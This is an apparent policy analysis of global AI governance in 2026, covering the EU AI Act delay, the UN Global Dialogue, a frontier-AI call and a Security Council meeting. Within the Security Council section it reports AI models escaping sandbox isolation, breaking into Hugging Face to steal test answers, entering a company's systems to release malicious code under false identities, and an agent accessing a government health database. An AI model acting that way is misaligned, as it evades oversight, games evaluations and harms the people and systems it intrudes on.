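| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No special duties | None |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Documentation; risk assessment for the most powerful | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later |

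The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and those whose systems produce results used there. If a firm in Brazil ranks job applicants for a German employer, the Act can apply even though the software never leaves Brazil. The Act exempts military uses. Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that its amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. The new date in the table applies to uses such as hiring and lending. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has a later date.

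The missing technical standards were a good reason for the delay, because companies would otherwise have had to follow rules without knowing how regulators would check compliance. But the delay weakens the EU's position at the UN. In May it wanted governments to agree on shared audit methods for high-risk systems, and two months later it postponed its own requirements for those systems. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, will take place seven months before those requirements apply. The EU has offered to share its experience of regulating AI, but by then it will not have enforced the largest part of its law.

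The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. From the same date, the Commission can demand transparency and measures against risk from companies that make advanced models, as Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, told the European Parliament. (Pisonero Hernández reported the speech for Agence Europe.)

The United States moved the other way on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence. An American company therefore faces a voluntary scheme at home and legal duties in Europe. It can follow both, but the two approaches differ more than they did when the EU made its statement in April.

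### A model for other countries, or one more set of rules

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world. A company may follow the EU's rules everywhere because making a separate European version would cost more, or another government may copy the rules into its own law. Either way, the differences between countries' rules shrink without a treaty. The AI Act has already reduced such differences inside the EU, where one law applies instead of the 27 national laws there could have been.

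Some governments have followed parts of the EU's AI Act, which Chatham House names as a good example of standards that other countries could adopt. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws in late 2025 that sort AI by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in 2024. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Brazil have since signed up to WAICO, so countries can borrow from European law while joining a Chinese organisation.

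But these laws are more alike in outline than in detail. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, and its law has no list of banned uses like the EU's. A company selling hiring software in Seoul and Berlin would still have to compare the two laws duty by duty, and a crosswalk would have to cover each new adaptation as well.

Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use of the technology and has no fines for companies. With this law and the American order, two of the world's largest economies have declined to copy the Act.

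Companies have less reason to follow European rules worldwide for AI than for physical products, because software is easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. If many companies do the same, people in different countries will get different AI products, and the Act will have added to fragmentation.

Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026), in *The European Union’s Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, write that laws such as the AI Act have had a major impact outside Europe, but that the EU's global role "remains an open question" now that great powers compete over technology. They draw on Bradford's comparison of three models: the EU puts people's rights first, the United States relies on the market, and China relies on the state to direct development. Each power tries to spread its own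 approach, and the EU has few leading AI companies to help it do so.

Vanhoonacker and colleagues also point out that most international rules on these technologies are voluntary, so the EU's binding rules may put its own companies at a disadvantage. This gives the EU a practical interest in the shared binding minimum it proposed at the UN. If other countries adopted similar duties, European companies would no longer be among the few bound by them. This helps to explain why governments with lighter rules might see the proposal as a request to take on the same costs as Europe.

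The Act would do most to reduce fragmentation if the EU also accepted evidence from countries whose laws differ from its own. The delay gives the EU until December 2027 to work out how, for example by deciding which parts of a South Korean risk assessment a European regulator could use. Without such arrangements, the Act will remain a demanding regional law, and countries that imitate it won't save their companies much work.

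## From the co-chairs' summary to the second Dialogue

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar published their summary of the Geneva meeting on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting ended. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the summary as an 18-page document on how the first Dialogue unfolded and where the process should go next. The two ambassadors' mandate ended when they published the summary, so other people became responsible for acting on it.

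### Four areas of convergence

The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which are listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office:

- AI holds great promise for development, as long as countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and partnerships are essential.
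- Governments and developers need to consider human rights, and especially the safety of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Governing AI is too large a task for any one state, business or organisation. Cooperation should advance interoperable approaches and promote "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", and the UN offers a platform for that work.

These are the co-chairs' own observations, and no government had to agree to them.

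The fourth area contains the EU's central request from April almost word for word. The EU can't take much credit for this, because the co-chairs' draft programme had mentioned "greater coherence" among existing processes a week before the EU spoke. "Complementarity" is also easy to support, because two initiatives complement each other if each does something the other does not, and most organisations already believe that about themselves. None of the four areas names an initiative that should change, merge or close.

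Child safety is a clearer success for the EU. It had wanted the Dialogue to address children specifically, and one of the four areas now includes them. Many others, including the Secretary-General, had also pushed for this. NYU CIC writes that child protection stood out among the recurring themes.

The co-chairs' wording on human rights is weaker than the EU's position. The EU had argued that human rights are binding obligations, but the co-chairs wrote only that they "must be considered", which allows a government to consider a right and then decide against it.

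In May the EU had asked the co-chairs to record disagreements as well as agreements. According to NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs did acknowledge that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This acknowledgement is honest but very general, since those three topics cover most of what governments could disagree about.

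Civil society groups asked for the summary to include "red lines" against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas contain no prohibitions. Some of the red lines would have been difficult for the co-chairs to include because the Dialogue covers only non-military AI.

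### What became of the follow-up mechanism

None of the four areas of convergence includes the mechanism that the EU requested in April to track whether governments carry out agreed principles.

Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue's outputs as co-chairs' summaries and contributions to wider UN follow-up. This follow-up tracks the discussion but not what governments do afterwards, and the voluntary Partnerships Hub does not track that either.

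The EU's next good opportunity is the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments can change what the Dialogue does. The EU would need support from many countries that have shown little interest in the idea, and it did not repeat the request in its own May or July statements.

### The September call on frontier AI

World leaders met in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate two weeks after the summary came out. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Much of the concern was about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

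On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, issued a joint statement. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
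2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

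By the next day, 21 countries backed the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Most leading models come from the United States or China, so the call came mostly from countries that use frontier models but do not build them.

The first request is oddly addressed, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories could require it as a condition of selling in their markets, which is roughly how the AI Act works. The United States had ruled out compulsory licensing in June, so American companies would probably face such a condition abroad before facing one at home.

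It is also unclear how the call fits with the EU's warning five months earlier about further fragmentation. The joint statement created no new forum, and its signatories wanted to start from existing mechanisms. But if UN members took up the third request, the result could be another international body alongside the OECD, the network of testing institutes, the Scientific Panel and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

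A new institution would fill a gap if it could verify what frontier developers report and call governments together when a model has become dangerous. No existing institution can do both. The Scientific Panel assesses research, the network of institutes runs tests but has no powers of inspection, and the Dialogue meets once a year. A new institution would add to the duplication if it also took on standards or incident reporting, because ISO and others already set standards and the OECD already has a common framework for reporting incidents.

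The coalition is broader than the G7, with signatories such as Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan signed too, although it belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. But the first 20 countries included none from Latin America and only eight of the EU's 27 members. A Commission president's signature does not commit the other EU governments, which is another reason to be careful about calling this an EU position.

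Rebecca Finlay, who had co-led the safety discussion in Geneva, had a different view of what was missing. In a Fortune commentary published the same day, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), she argued that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks is "already in our hands".

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The 15-member Security Council met on 23 September at France's request. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, although the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The Council had discussed AI before, but NYU CIC describes this as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

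France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and later explained why he had called it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He described two sets of incidents that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that should have isolated them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also not supposed to have internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code using false identities.

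The first incident began two days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, so the delegates could not discuss it. This timing supports Jaan Tallinn's complaint in Geneva that a yearly cycle is too slow. The Scientific Panel responded more quickly, with a brief in September on the risks of AI agents.

France also had to show that AI belonged on the Council's agenda, which is limited to peace and security. According to NYU CIC, France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This is a sensible argument for the Council, but it makes the division of work at the UN less clear, because the same civilian model could now come up in the Dialogue as a safety issue and in the Council as a threat to peace.

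Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning applied to other forums as well as the Council, including the Dialogue. Xinhua's Chinese service reported that he also said rapid progress was no reason to pause. His position was milder than in 2025, when he used the words "totally reject", at least in allowing for some international discussion, but it leaves little room for a new institution with powers of verification.

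According to Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said in his speech that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He repeated China's call for coordinated standards and a global framework agreed through the UN.

Much of this could have come from the EU's own statements, except for who gets the blame. Fu did not name Pax Silica in Xinhua's report, but the description fits how China sees it, and the EU had joined that group three months earlier. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he called an open platform. It could still divide the work on standards if some of the largest economies stay out.

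Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. The last point conflicts with a forum that includes companies and civil society. Britain's foreign secretary, by contrast, said people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated.

Two of the five countries with a veto, the United States and Russia, opposed strong international control, though for different reasons. The Council is unlikely to create binding rules for frontier AI while they do. Barrot called the meeting the first step in an effort at international regulation that would take time but was irreversible. Calling it irreversible seems premature, since the United States, which has the most frontier developers, had just argued against such regulation.

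### Five ways to report an AI incident

The experts and company heads who addressed the Council agreed with one another more than the governments did. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

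Sam Altman of OpenAI supported common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks. He also asked for fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states evaluate frontier models. Their support is significant because their companies would be subject to the rules and their models had caused the incidents, though the companies also have an interest in rules they can help to design.

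The United States and China, meanwhile, had reached what NYU CIC calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents. This was direct cooperation between governments, which Kratsios had left room for when he rejected global governance in 2025. The result was several overlapping plans for the same subject:

| Plan | What it involves | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica's package, July | Compatible incident reports by May 2027 | Countries at their own pace |
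| September call | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Governments and regional organisations |
| Bengio's proposal | A common definition and reporting mechanism | Countries internationally |
| Altman's proposal | Fast reports and secure warnings | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts |
| US–China deal | AI incidents | Two governments |

These plans may have different purposes. A regulator wants to find patterns over months or years, while a power company needs a warning within hours. Two rival states may mainly want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. One system might not serve all of them, so some separate systems could be sensible.

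A private channel between the US and China would still leave most countries out. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A two-country arrangement does not by itself help Australia learn about such an incident or help other countries prevent the next one. If the two governments used the OECD's existing definition of an incident, or published their own, other countries could at least make their reports comparable.

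Incident reporting is probably the best available test of the EU's request for coherence. Governments that disagree about licences, human rights and global institutions all have reasons to want it, and they could adopt a common reporting form without changing their AI laws.

### Another text from Paris

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November and commits its signatories to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Dutch government, which had also published the September call, published the text on Government.nl the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree that frontier models carry global risks and that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone.

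The co-chairs of the Dialogue had written nearly the same sentence in September. Governments readily agree that they need one another, but they keep saying so in separate documents. Britain may add another venue. Stanciuc reported in September that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

This is the fragmentation of forums that the EU warned about, although most of the steps are easy to defend. After the July incidents, few governments wanted to wait until May. The burden falls on officials who have to follow every process, and it will grow if each text leads to its own meetings and reporting forms.

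### Preparing for May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, appointed ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis to co-chair it, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

South Korea has its own AI law, a large chip industry and a seat in Pax Silica, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and will depend on AI that others build. If they can agree on what small countries should do about rules written for large ones, that would be useful in itself.

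Cha and Williams have six and a half months between their appointment and the second Dialogue, while their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, had about eight before the Geneva session. Their task is also harder, because they must seek the "common understandings on priority areas" expected of the second Dialogue, in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

Resolution 79/325 does not define "common understanding." The term could mean a short list of subjects, which governments might agree on quickly, or a statement of what they should do about each subject, which would take much longer. The General Assembly could adopt a text over American objections, as it did when it approved the Scientific Panel's members, but a majority vote would not show that the United States shared the understanding.

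Companies and civil society also have a smaller formal role in this part of the work, because the resolution calls for intergovernmental consultations. Global Partners Digital already rates the Dialogue as only "partly open", with barriers that make it harder for civil society to take part. The EU wanted governments and other participants to work together between sessions, and it will have to press for that while the most important negotiations take place among governments.

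The United Nations says the session will be held back-to-back with its annual forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, which may spare small delegations a second trip. The timing also suits the Group of 77, which sees AI mainly as a development issue, and may draw more officials who work on development than on regulation.

The UN will have a new Secretary-General by the second Dialogue. António Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026 and his successor starts in January, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a key task for the successor will be to build on the initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva, such as the child safety pledge and the Global Fund for AI.

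These could fade quickly if the next Secretary-General has other priorities. The new Secretary-General will also propose the Scientific Panel's next members if the Panel survives the review.

### Proposals for the months between sessions

In mid-November the new co-chairs were still shaping their roadmap, according to NYU CIC. More than four of the ten months between the two sessions had passed. In May the EU had suggested using this period for informal working groups and regular thematic consultations, but there is little sign that either has begun.

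The most detailed plan predates the first Dialogue. In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij proposed a multi-year process with six results, including a framework for evaluating frontier AI and guidelines for governments' own use of the technology. Two of the six closely match the EU's request: a "regulatory interoperability mechanism" to help different legal systems work together while countries keep their sovereignty, and a paper setting out options for making the institutions that deal with AI more coherent.

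An options paper suits the Dialogue because it would give governments something specific to accept or reject without binding them. It would also answer the EU's call in May for an honest review of which forums work and which duplicate others. The full plan would be harder to carry out because it needs several more years, which nobody can promise before the September review.

Joris de Mooij, who co-wrote that plan, has since suggested a more modest starting point. In NYU CIC's November article, he argues that the co-chairs should use the Scientific Panel's findings to guide their consultations and the structure of the May session. The Panel must already present its work at every Dialogue. Using its findings this way could make the discussion more specific than the three-minute speeches in Geneva. The idea resembles a suggestion made in Geneva to match the Panel's working groups to the Dialogue's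 clusters.

However, evidence can settle only some of the questions on the agenda. Research can show how often AI agents break out of a test, but not whether the Dialogue should spend more time on that problem than on computing power for poor countries. The United States also voted against the Panel's membership, so it may not accept the Panel's report as neutral.

Civil society groups want the co-chairs and UN staff to consult a wider range of people by attending the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. Using an existing forum would be cheap, but it would do less for people who cannot afford to travel to either the forum or the Dialogue.

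The strongest doubt, which applies to every plan, concerns the Dialogue's universal membership. NYU CIC supports a larger role for the UN, but it acknowledges that this membership, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The easiest understanding for 193 countries to reach is one that changes nothing. A commitment to use compatible forms for incident reports, with a named body to maintain them and a date for the first exchange, would be a small result for two years of work, but more than the first Dialogue agreed on.
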